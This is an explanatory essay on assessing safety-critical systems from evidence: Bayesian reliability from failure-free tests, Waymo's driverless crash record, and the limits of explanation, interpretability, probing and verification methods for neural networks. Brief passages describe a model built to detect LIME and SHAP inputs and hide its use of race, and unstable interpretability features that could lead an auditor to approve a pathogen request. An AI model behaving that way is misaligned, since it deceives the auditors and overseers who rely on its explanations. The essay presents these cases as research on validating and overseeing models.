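Engineers usually have some reason to trust a safety-critical system before they test it in operation. Bayesian inference can take this into account by starting from a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updating it with the test results. But few assessors could justify a complete prior. They might be able to defend only a single statement, such as "we are 75% confident that the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000".

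Conservative Bayesian inference uses only what the assessor can defend. Let X be the unknown probability of failure on a demand, b the highest acceptable value, and ε a stricter goal that the designers aimed for. The method works as follows:

1. The assessor states a probability θ that the system already meets the goal, meaning X ≤ ε.
2. Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in X ≤ b after the tests.
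3. If the tests produce no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on X = ε and the rest on a value just above b. An acceptable system then has the highest failure rate the goal allows, and an unacceptable one is only just unacceptable, which makes it hardest to detect.
4. After n demands without a failure, Bayes's rule gives a confidence of

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose the goal ε is one in 100,000 and the limit b is one in 10,000. An assessor who starts 75% confident in the goal reaches 99% confidence in the limit after about 39,000 failure-free demands. One who starts at 25% needs about 63,000. The ordinary calculation, which ignores prior knowledge, gives 46,000.

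Filling in the rest of the prior for convenience can produce much more optimistic results. People often treat every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under that assumption, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99% probability that the next 46 will succeed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, kept only a few of that prior's probabilities and assumed the worst case for the rest. They needed between 39,000 and 47,000 demands to support the same claim.

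They also found that with some weak priors, no number of successes can make up for a single failure. If the assessor has stated only one probability, as in step 1, the worst prior may allow just two possibilities, a perfect program and one that almost always fails. Even after a million successes, one failure rules out the perfect program and leaves only the other. This absurd-looking result shows that the assessor's stated beliefs were too weak to support a conclusion. To avoid it, the assessor needs evidence for further statements about X.

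### Doubts about independent tests

These calculations also assume that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops this assumption. Its model has two unknowns, the probability X that any one test fails and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals X, the tests are independent. If λ = 1, every test has the same outcome as the first. A program that fails on slightly more than one demand in 10,000 then has about a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million. Something similar could happen in practice if all the test cases were unusually easy, or if the software that judges the results recorded failures as successes.

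Even a small doubt of this kind can eventually outweigh a clean record. Suppose an assessor starts with these beliefs:

- a 75% probability that the program fails on one demand in 100,000 and the tests are independent,
- a 24% probability that it fails on slightly more than one in 10,000 and the tests are independent, and
- a 1% probability that it fails on slightly more than one in 10,000 and every test has the same outcome.

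Bayes's rule then gives the following confidence that the program meets the limit of one failure in 10,000 demands.

| Tests without a failure | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 50,000 | 97.5% |
| 500,000 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

At first, each success makes it less likely that the program is the worse one and the tests are independent. But even the better program should fail about five times in 500,000 independent tests, so if there are no failures, the most likely remaining explanation is a fault in the tests.

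The assessor in this example assigned no probability to a failure rate much below one in 100,000. If the assessor had instead started out 75% confident that the program had no faults, confidence would have risen to about 98.7% and stayed there. An assessor might hold that initial belief about a short program after proving it correct, but could hardly hold it about a neural network that drives a car.

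Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the evidence from failure-free tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example with 100,000 failure-free tests. An assessor who assumes the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0047%. If the assessor starts with only a 0.35% doubt about independence, the bound rises to 10%, about 2,000 times higher. The higher bound is a worst case and doesn't imply that most systems are that unreliable, but 100,000 failure-free tests can't by themselves justify the lower one.

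A few failures can help an assessor because they rule out the possibility that every test must succeed. If a long run of successes follows, confidence can approach certainty, although this may take very many tests. But confidence stays at zero if the failures were isolated and the assessor's initial confidence in the goal was no greater than the doubt about independence. In that case, testers need other evidence before they continue, such as whether the tests catch known faults planted in the program.

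### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Driverless cars use machine learning for much of their driving, which rules out most of the established ways of verifying safety-critical software. This makes their record on the road especially important. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how long that record would have to be. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

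No fleet is likely to avoid deaths forever. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving if the rate were like that of human drivers. About 96 people would die over that distance, and the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive it.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) repeated the first calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles without a death, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. The 90% confidence would have to come from earlier evidence, such as simulations or checks of simple backup systems that can stop the car, so the shorter test is only as reliable as that evidence.

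The software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow cars onto the road in large numbers, while Jones's calculation assumed they were already there. Regulators face the same problem with airliners. Past records show that most types have been safe, but regulators must decide in advance whether a new type will be. A large fleet produces evidence much faster, but other road users bear the risk while that evidence accumulates.

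### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the longest such record discussed here. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
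|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, whereas the benchmark predicts 58. An exact 95% interval for a count of three extends only to about nine, so chance can't explain the difference. Waymo uses police reports to classify serious injuries and marks a case as unknown until the report arrives. The count could therefore still rise, but it would have to rise many times over to approach the benchmark.

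The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. It found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

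IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%. The two analyses cover different periods and use different methods, so their agreement is good evidence that Waymo's result isn't due to its choice of benchmark. IIHS did its own analysis, but it relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash reports.

### Checking the comparison

Small choices in a benchmark can greatly change the result. The US has about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the right comparison is with crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate instead would make Waymo look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers. Waymo publishes its data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed papers, so outsiders can check such choices.

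Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo raises its benchmark for injuries to allow for this. Without the adjustment, its 82% reduction in injuries would be about three quarters. Waymo doesn't adjust its benchmark for serious injuries, so the 95% reduction in those doesn't depend on the estimate.

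IIHS instead removed Waymo's minor incidents. Its researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to report. Since people often fail to report crashes they should report, this method may understate Waymo's advantage. If human drivers had left a third of comparable crashes in San Francisco unreported, the 35% reduction there would become 57%.

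The kind of crash probably matters too. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS figures, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A driverless car has limited control over the driver behind it. Its sensors are also expensive, so a light bump can cause damage costly enough to exceed the threshold for a police report.

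Streets within a city differ in risk, and taxis spend more time on some than others, so Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most. It can't do the same for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The comparison covers only surface streets, since Waymo has driven relatively few miles on freeways. Its cities also get hardly any snow. Applying the figures to freeways in a snowy country would therefore involve a large distribution shift.

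The benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. That is appropriate for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces average driving, but a careful driver choosing between a new car and a Waymo taxi would want a different comparison. Insurance data covering 25 million miles partly address this. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims compared with all insured vehicles and 90% fewer compared with recent models. No similar figure exists for sober and attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

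### Deaths and new software

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 US average, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. And the national average covers all roads, so it isn't the right benchmark for city streets.

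The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely if driverless cars have roughly the same ratio of deaths to serious injuries as human drivers. But they might have rare faults that people don't, and the crashes those faults cause might have a different ratio. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes people cause, but crashes caused by people can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

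The cars also changed while the record was being collected. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software and hardware versions, as safety researchers commonly do, because each version has driven too few. The total shows how safe the service has been on average, but the latest version could be better or worse. All the cars in a fleet can run the same software, so a faulty update could cause many crashes in a short time. A calculation that assumes miles are independent would not allow for this.

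Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new evidence an update requires. Suppose the old version has just driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor had 90% prior confidence that it met the goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. The number of further miles without a death then depends on the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
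|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city. At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor has only indirect evidence that it meets the goal. A company that updates its cars often would struggle to collect 170 million miles for each version, so it needs strong evidence from simulations and other tests that an update does no harm. Waymo uses a separate process to approve each release and treats the crash record as a later check on that process.

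### What monitoring has to record

Companies in the United States have to report crashes involving driverless cars, but not how many miles the cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety couldn't calculate those companies' crash rates. The researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and read the remaining descriptions by hand, which they consider unsustainable as the fleets grow.

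For the evidence to accumulate, every operator would have to record at least

- the miles driven, with the place, type of road, time and weather, and whether a person was supervising,
- the software and hardware version in use on each of those miles, and
- every crash above a common threshold of severity, with the number of people hurt and how badly.

Some of these details are missing even from the crash reports. The federal reports list the worst injury in each crash but not the number of people injured, and for part of 2025 they omitted the postcode. Researchers also need better records of human driving, such as mileage by time of day, because a driverless car's crash rate is hard to interpret without a comparable rate for human drivers.

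The same records could help assessors judge future systems. Conservative Bayesian inference depends heavily on the confidence an assessor has before operation begins, and the best basis for that confidence is how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry wasn't collecting this information, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program later turned out to be false. If operators recorded the results of their checks before each release alongside the crashes that followed, an assessor could base a prior on past outcomes instead of expert opinion.

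## Evidence from inside the model

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers had also trained a model made of readable rules, and one rule lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. Rich Caruana and colleagues recount the study in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and judged them too risky to use. They preferred logistic regression because they could read the model and look for similar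 patterns. Durán's example of a misread pneumonia model comes from this study.

Held-out data from the same hospitals could not have revealed the danger. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model trained on the hospitals' records predicts 5%. The held-out asthmatic patients also got intensive care and died at the same rate, so the model is perfectly calibrated for them. The 20% appears nowhere in the data, and a larger test set would only estimate the 5% more precisely. Records from other hospitals wouldn't help either if doctors there treat asthma the same way. If a hospital then sends asthmatic patients home because of their low predicted risk, 20% of them die instead of 5%. A randomised trial could detect this, but only through the extra deaths among patients sent home.

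The readable rule let doctors catch the problem before it harmed anyone, but only because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and knew how hospitals treat it. Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start in such cases. People who have to judge an opaque model often use software designed to explain its outputs.

### Explaining single predictions

A post-hoc explanation is a readable account of a finished model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Three kinds are common:

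- **LIME** makes many altered copies of an input, for example by greying out parts of an image, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original. The largest weights show which parts mattered.
- **SHAP** divides the difference between this prediction and the average prediction among the inputs.
- **Saliency maps** highlight the pixels where a tiny change would alter the output most.

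To see how SHAP works, suppose a model's average predicted risk is 10%. It predicts 16% given only that a patient is old, 6% given only that he has asthma, and 8% given both. If age is added first, it contributes +6 points, and asthma then contributes −8. If asthma is added first, it contributes −4, and age then contributes +2. SHAP averages over the two orders, which gives +4 for age and −6 for asthma. These add up to −2, the difference between the patient's predicted risk of 8% and the average of 10%.

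LIME and the general version of SHAP need only black-box access, so they examine a model's behaviour more than its internal workings. Saliency maps usually require access to the model's parameters.

The best-known demonstration of LIME uses a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), built the classifier to fail, though Grote and colleagues cite it as a model that relied on the wrong feature. Ribeiro's team picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was, and fitted a logistic regression to features from a ready-made image network. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 students with training in machine learning. Two predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations,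 ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cause. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The demonstration shows that people can recognise an obvious shortcut when an explanation highlights it. It is weak evidence that explanations will reveal faults that nobody planted, especially ones that are harder to see than snow.

### How the explanations hold up

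In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Both changes should alter a map greatly. Simple gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, changed little and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training. A radiologist might find such a map convincing because it outlines the tumour, even though it would outline the tumour almost as well for a network that had learned nothing.

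A method that passes these checks can still miss shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on images with added artefacts, such as a tag, a stripe or a blurred background, and confirmed that the networks relied on them. They then measured whether several kinds of explanation would reveal this to someone who didn't know which artefact to look for. The explanations mostly failed, especially with the blur, which has no location to highlight. Some also indicated reliance on an artefact when the network didn't use it. An explanation that shows no shortcuts is therefore poor evidence that the model has none.

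Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 21 had encountered this problem in their work, and few had a principled way to choose between explanations. A developer can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that used race to predict reoffending in real cases, but switched to a harmless rule when it detected the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The resulting explanations hid the model's use of race.

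Some of these failures are unavoidable. SHAP's contributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, and the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate contributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, methods with these two properties can do no better than guessing at simple questions about the model, such as whether raising an input would raise the output.

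A model with a single input shows why. Suppose it predicts a 30% risk from a patient's blood pressure, and its average prediction is 20%. Blood pressure is the only input, so its contribution must be the full difference of +10 points. The contribution is the same whether the predicted risk is still rising with blood pressure at that point or is past a peak and falling, so it doesn't tell a doctor whether lowering the blood pressure would lower the prediction. She can find out by entering a lower blood pressure and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise found that running a model repeatedly on chosen inputs can answer a specific question about it better than these methods do.

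### Why a faithful explanation may not describe the world

Scientists also use explanations to learn about the thing a model predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this doesn't follow even from a perfect model with a perfect explanation:

1. To establish that a model is reliable, people compare its outputs with outcomes in the world.
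2. To establish that an explanation is faithful, they compare it with the model.
3. Neither comparison involves the mechanism that produces the outcomes. Two models can give identical outputs by different means. Both are then equally reliable, and each can have a faithful explanation, but the two explanations describe different mechanisms.

For example, a sufficiently detailed table of lengths, angles and periods could predict a pendulum's swing as accurately as anyone wanted. A faithful explanation of its predictions would describe how to look up a number, without mentioning gravity.

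Oh and Jin take their practical examples from a study in which Alex DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the letters that mark a patient's left and right. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The networks did much worse at new hospitals. The maps had highlighted the markers in the same way as the lungs, so people needed to know where the images came from, and what radiologists look at, to see that the markers were a shortcut.

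A worse case is a shortcut that works in every available dataset. The way staff position a patient for the X-ray may be one, since it had the same relationship to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If sick patients always lie in one position and healthy patients in another, a model that detects the position makes the same predictions as one that detects the disease, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. A sick patient in the position used for healthy ones would. Testers have to create that case by editing an image, or find a ward that puts everyone in the same position.

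One possible reply is to build known causes into the model so that it can't use anything else. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation may then describe the real structure, but only because the modeller supplied that structure from outside knowledge. This seems right, and Martius and Lampert could likewise recognise the correct pendulum equation in their network because physicists already knew it.

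The argument is about understanding and has little bearing on prediction. Oh and Jin agree that a good enough record can justify believing a model's output. They also accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, if someone then tests them empirically. The positioning example matters most for validation, because a model that relies on position will fail on any ward that changes its routine.

### Recovering the algorithm

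Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm that a trained network carries out by studying its parameters and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. If they fully succeeded, a black-box model would become a white-box one.

Researchers have come close in very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. All 151 worked similarly. The network gives each number a weight, called attention, which becomes about 3.4 times as large when the number increases by one. It then copies the number with the most weight.

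There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can measure the accuracy exactly by trying them all. Gross and colleagues also wrote shorter proofs, which use knowledge of the mechanism to avoid trying every input.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
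| Use the full mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on the fact that if one of these networks gives the right answer on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that contain those numbers. This means there are far fewer cases to check.

Shorter proofs establish less because the mechanism describes the network only approximately. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which everything the description leaves out favours a wrong answer. These omitted effects are small and largely cancel in practice, but nobody knows a short argument for why they should, so in the proof they add up. Among comparable proofs, the accuracy bound was tighter for networks that matched the description more closely. The proved accuracy therefore also measures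 how good an explanation is, a measure that most saliency maps lack.

For measuring accuracy alone, the shorter proofs are worse than an ordinary test. If one of these networks made eight errors on 10,000 random sequences, we could be 95% confident that its accuracy was at least 99.8%. The proofs give lower figures but carry no risk of an unlucky sample. They also require an exact formula for the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for diagnosing pneumonia.

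*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes later proofs for networks that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and related operations. More detailed explanations again gave better bounds. Researchers had to write these proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

### Internal signs of how a model will generalise

Knowing something about how a network works internally can be useful even if we don't know its complete algorithm. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, all acceptable strings were properly nested, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while all unacceptable strings had unequal numbers. A network could therefore classify these strings correctly either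 by counting brackets or by checking the nesting.

All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind, so a held-out test couldn't show whether a network had learned to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets or to check their nesting. Strings such as ")(" can show this because they have equal numbers of each bracket but are nested incorrectly. On these strings, most networks followed one of the two rules, and a few judged by the first bracket alone. Networks with only one layer never learned to check the nesting.

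Li and colleagues then examined which brackets each network attended to on ordinary strings. Networks whose attention tracked the places where nesting breaks down usually rejected the badly nested strings, so internal evidence from familiar inputs predicted behaviour on unfamiliar ones. But disabling some of these attention patterns showed that they had been working against the nesting rule, so although they were a sign of the rule, they did not cause it.

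This result is promising but small in scale. Li and colleagues confirmed the connection by testing hundreds of similar networks on the new strings, but nobody has hundreds of similar large language models to test. Anyone who thought of badly nested strings could also have tested a network on them directly. The method would be most valuable when nobody has thought of the condition that causes failure, but *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting failures to generalise a significant challenge for current interpretability.

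Large language models are harder to interpret because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers commonly train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the model's activations using only a few features at a time, and label each feature by the text that activates it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how stable these features are when someone rewords a sentence. In OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, roughly 11 of an autoencoder's 20 strongest features remained after one word was changed to a synonym, and fewer than five remained after the sentence was rephrased. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 17 and 14.

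In one example, the strongest features for a request concern growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would approve the request. Some of the instability comes from the language model, since GPT-2 predicted a different next word 21% of the time when one word was replaced with a synonym. Still, the labels describe the second network, so an auditor needs evidence that this network matches the language model on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones.

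### Do probes catch failures that behaviour hides?

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something from a network's activations, such as whether the network's answer will be wrong. People can train one without understanding the network's mechanism. If the activations contain signs of failure that the outputs don't, a probe could catch errors that behavioural tests miss.

Two studies from 2026 found signs of failure in the activations of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* compared ways of detecting failure in 660 runs. A detector that used the activations had an AUC of 0.787, better than detectors based on the text or structure of the run. Part of its success came from the length of the runs, and after a correction for length its AUC fell to 0.679. A text-based detector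 fell to 0.543, hardly better than chance. These figures are uncertain because the runs included only 64 trusted successes.

*Doomed from the Start* (2026) used probes to stop agents early when they were likely to fail. For one small model on a simulated shopping task, a probe gave savings of 41.6%, compared with 9.9% for a behaviour-only monitor at the same recall target. Adding the behavioural features to the probe didn't improve it. The monitor used only simple behavioural features, so a better one might narrow the gap.

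Two other studies are less encouraging. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected corrupted reasoning almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.98, but did not predict whether the model would fail. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), probes missed about half of the wrong attempts that had come close to a right answer, and 71% to 82% of the others. The latter study used more than 20,000 wrong attempts at each of two model sizes, and the larger model's failures weren't generally easier to detect.

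These results may be compatible. A model can recover from a corrupted step, so detecting the step isn't enough to predict whether the attempt will succeed. And a model that lacks a fact may have nothing in its activations that indicates its answer is wrong.

A successful probe also shows only that information is present in the model, as Manek points out in the study of whether models recognise tests. The study's strongest probe result, an AUC of 0.873, came from a model with a billion parameters that did no better than chance when asked directly. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. A probe is also a predictive model, so it needs its own validation.

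### Proving limits for every input in a region

Formal verification of a neural network starts from a region of inputs and calculates limits on the output of each layer in turn, through to the final one. If the final limits are tight enough, they prove that a property holds for every input in the region.

Suppose a network has one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and two units, u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x). Its output is y = 2u + v, and a designer wants to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

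1. Carry the range forward. Both u and v lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 3. This is true but too loose to prove the limit. For y to reach 3, u and v would both have to be 1, so x would have to be 1 and −1 at once.
2. Split the range at zero. If x is at least 0, then v = 0 and y lies between 0 and 2. If x is at most 0, then u = 0 and y lies between 0 and 1.
3. Every x belongs to one of these halves, so y never exceeds 2.

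These two short calculations cover infinitely many inputs. If the designer had wanted a limit of 1.5, the tool would have found a counterexample, such as x = 1. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases. Leading tools avoid most of this splitting by tracking how each unit depends on the input, and they split only where the limits they calculate are still too loose.

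Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* on problems involving networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters. One set used 45 networks, each with 300 units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In the main track, the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The time limit averaged a little over two minutes.

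The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. The vision transformers in the competition had only about 70,000 parameters, because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. Ladner and Althoff checked individual layers of a language model because, they say, verifiers can't yet handle a whole one.

Verifiers can also have faults. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. One unfinished tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug. The runner-up, which had no recorded errors, is largely the work of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its users don't need to trust that model if they can check the results, which is easy for a counterexample but harder for a proof. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many tools also assume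 exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to a limit may cross it despite a proof that it won't.

### A proof covers only the property someone wrote down

Most verification problems for image classifiers concern small changes to a particular picture. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 66% of them, a tool proved that the network would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. With 3,072 values per image, each proof covers more than 10²¹⁴⁷ altered versions of the picture, too many to test one by one.

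The proof doesn't apply to a photograph of the same dog from another angle, which differs by far more than two steps. The 66% is also a held-out estimate, so extending it to new images requires the usual sampling assumptions. The guarantee also comes with lower accuracy. Developers trained this network specifically to be robust and easier to verify, and it makes errors on 16.5% of the images, compared with less than 6% for some ordinary networks.

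Walker and Lomuscio show how proofs could tighten an error bound based on held-out test cases. Suppose a tool has proved that a network makes no errors in a region that contains 90% of future cases. Their formula then reduces the margin for 10,000 test cases from 1.2 to 0.9 percentage points. Drawing all 10,000 cases from the other 10% would reduce it to 0.12 points. But the tester has to know what share of future cases falls in the verified region. For photographs, small regions around old pictures probably contain almost no new ones. The tester also has to know the right answer throughout the region, since a proof that the network's answer never changes doesn't show that the answer is correct.

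The property that matters can be hard to write down. For the pneumonia network, a hospital might require that changing a patient's record from "no asthma" to "asthma" never lowers the predicted risk. The competition's older standard format couldn't express a comparison between two runs of the same network, but the version it introduced in 2026 can. A verifier might well find a counterexample in the pneumonia network at once, but somebody would first have to suspect that the network handles asthma wrongly.

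### Using inside evidence alongside tests

When a shortcut works throughout the test data, looking inside the model may be the only way to notice it before the model causes harm. Testers can easily check a suspected shortcut by covering the marker on an X-ray or changing one entry in a record and seeing whether the prediction changes. Even an explanation that is often wrong can help find shortcuts, as long as nobody takes its failure to reveal a shortcut as evidence that there is none. Some reliabilists, as Grote and colleagues describe, regard explanations as at best an additional check on plausibility, which undervalues this use.

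Testers can also use evidence from inside the model to decide where to look. A hospital that finds a rule about asthma in its model can examine the outcomes of its asthmatic patients first, instead of relying on a random sample that may include too few of them. Formal proofs also cover inputs that nobody has tried, but only for properties that someone can state exactly.

These methods compare the model with an explanation, with its own internal signals, or with a rule that a person wrote. None of them measures the model's error rate on real patients. If the pneumonia researchers had deleted the asthma rule, the model would have predicted a higher risk for asthmatic patients, but only patient outcomes could have shown whether that prediction was accurate.
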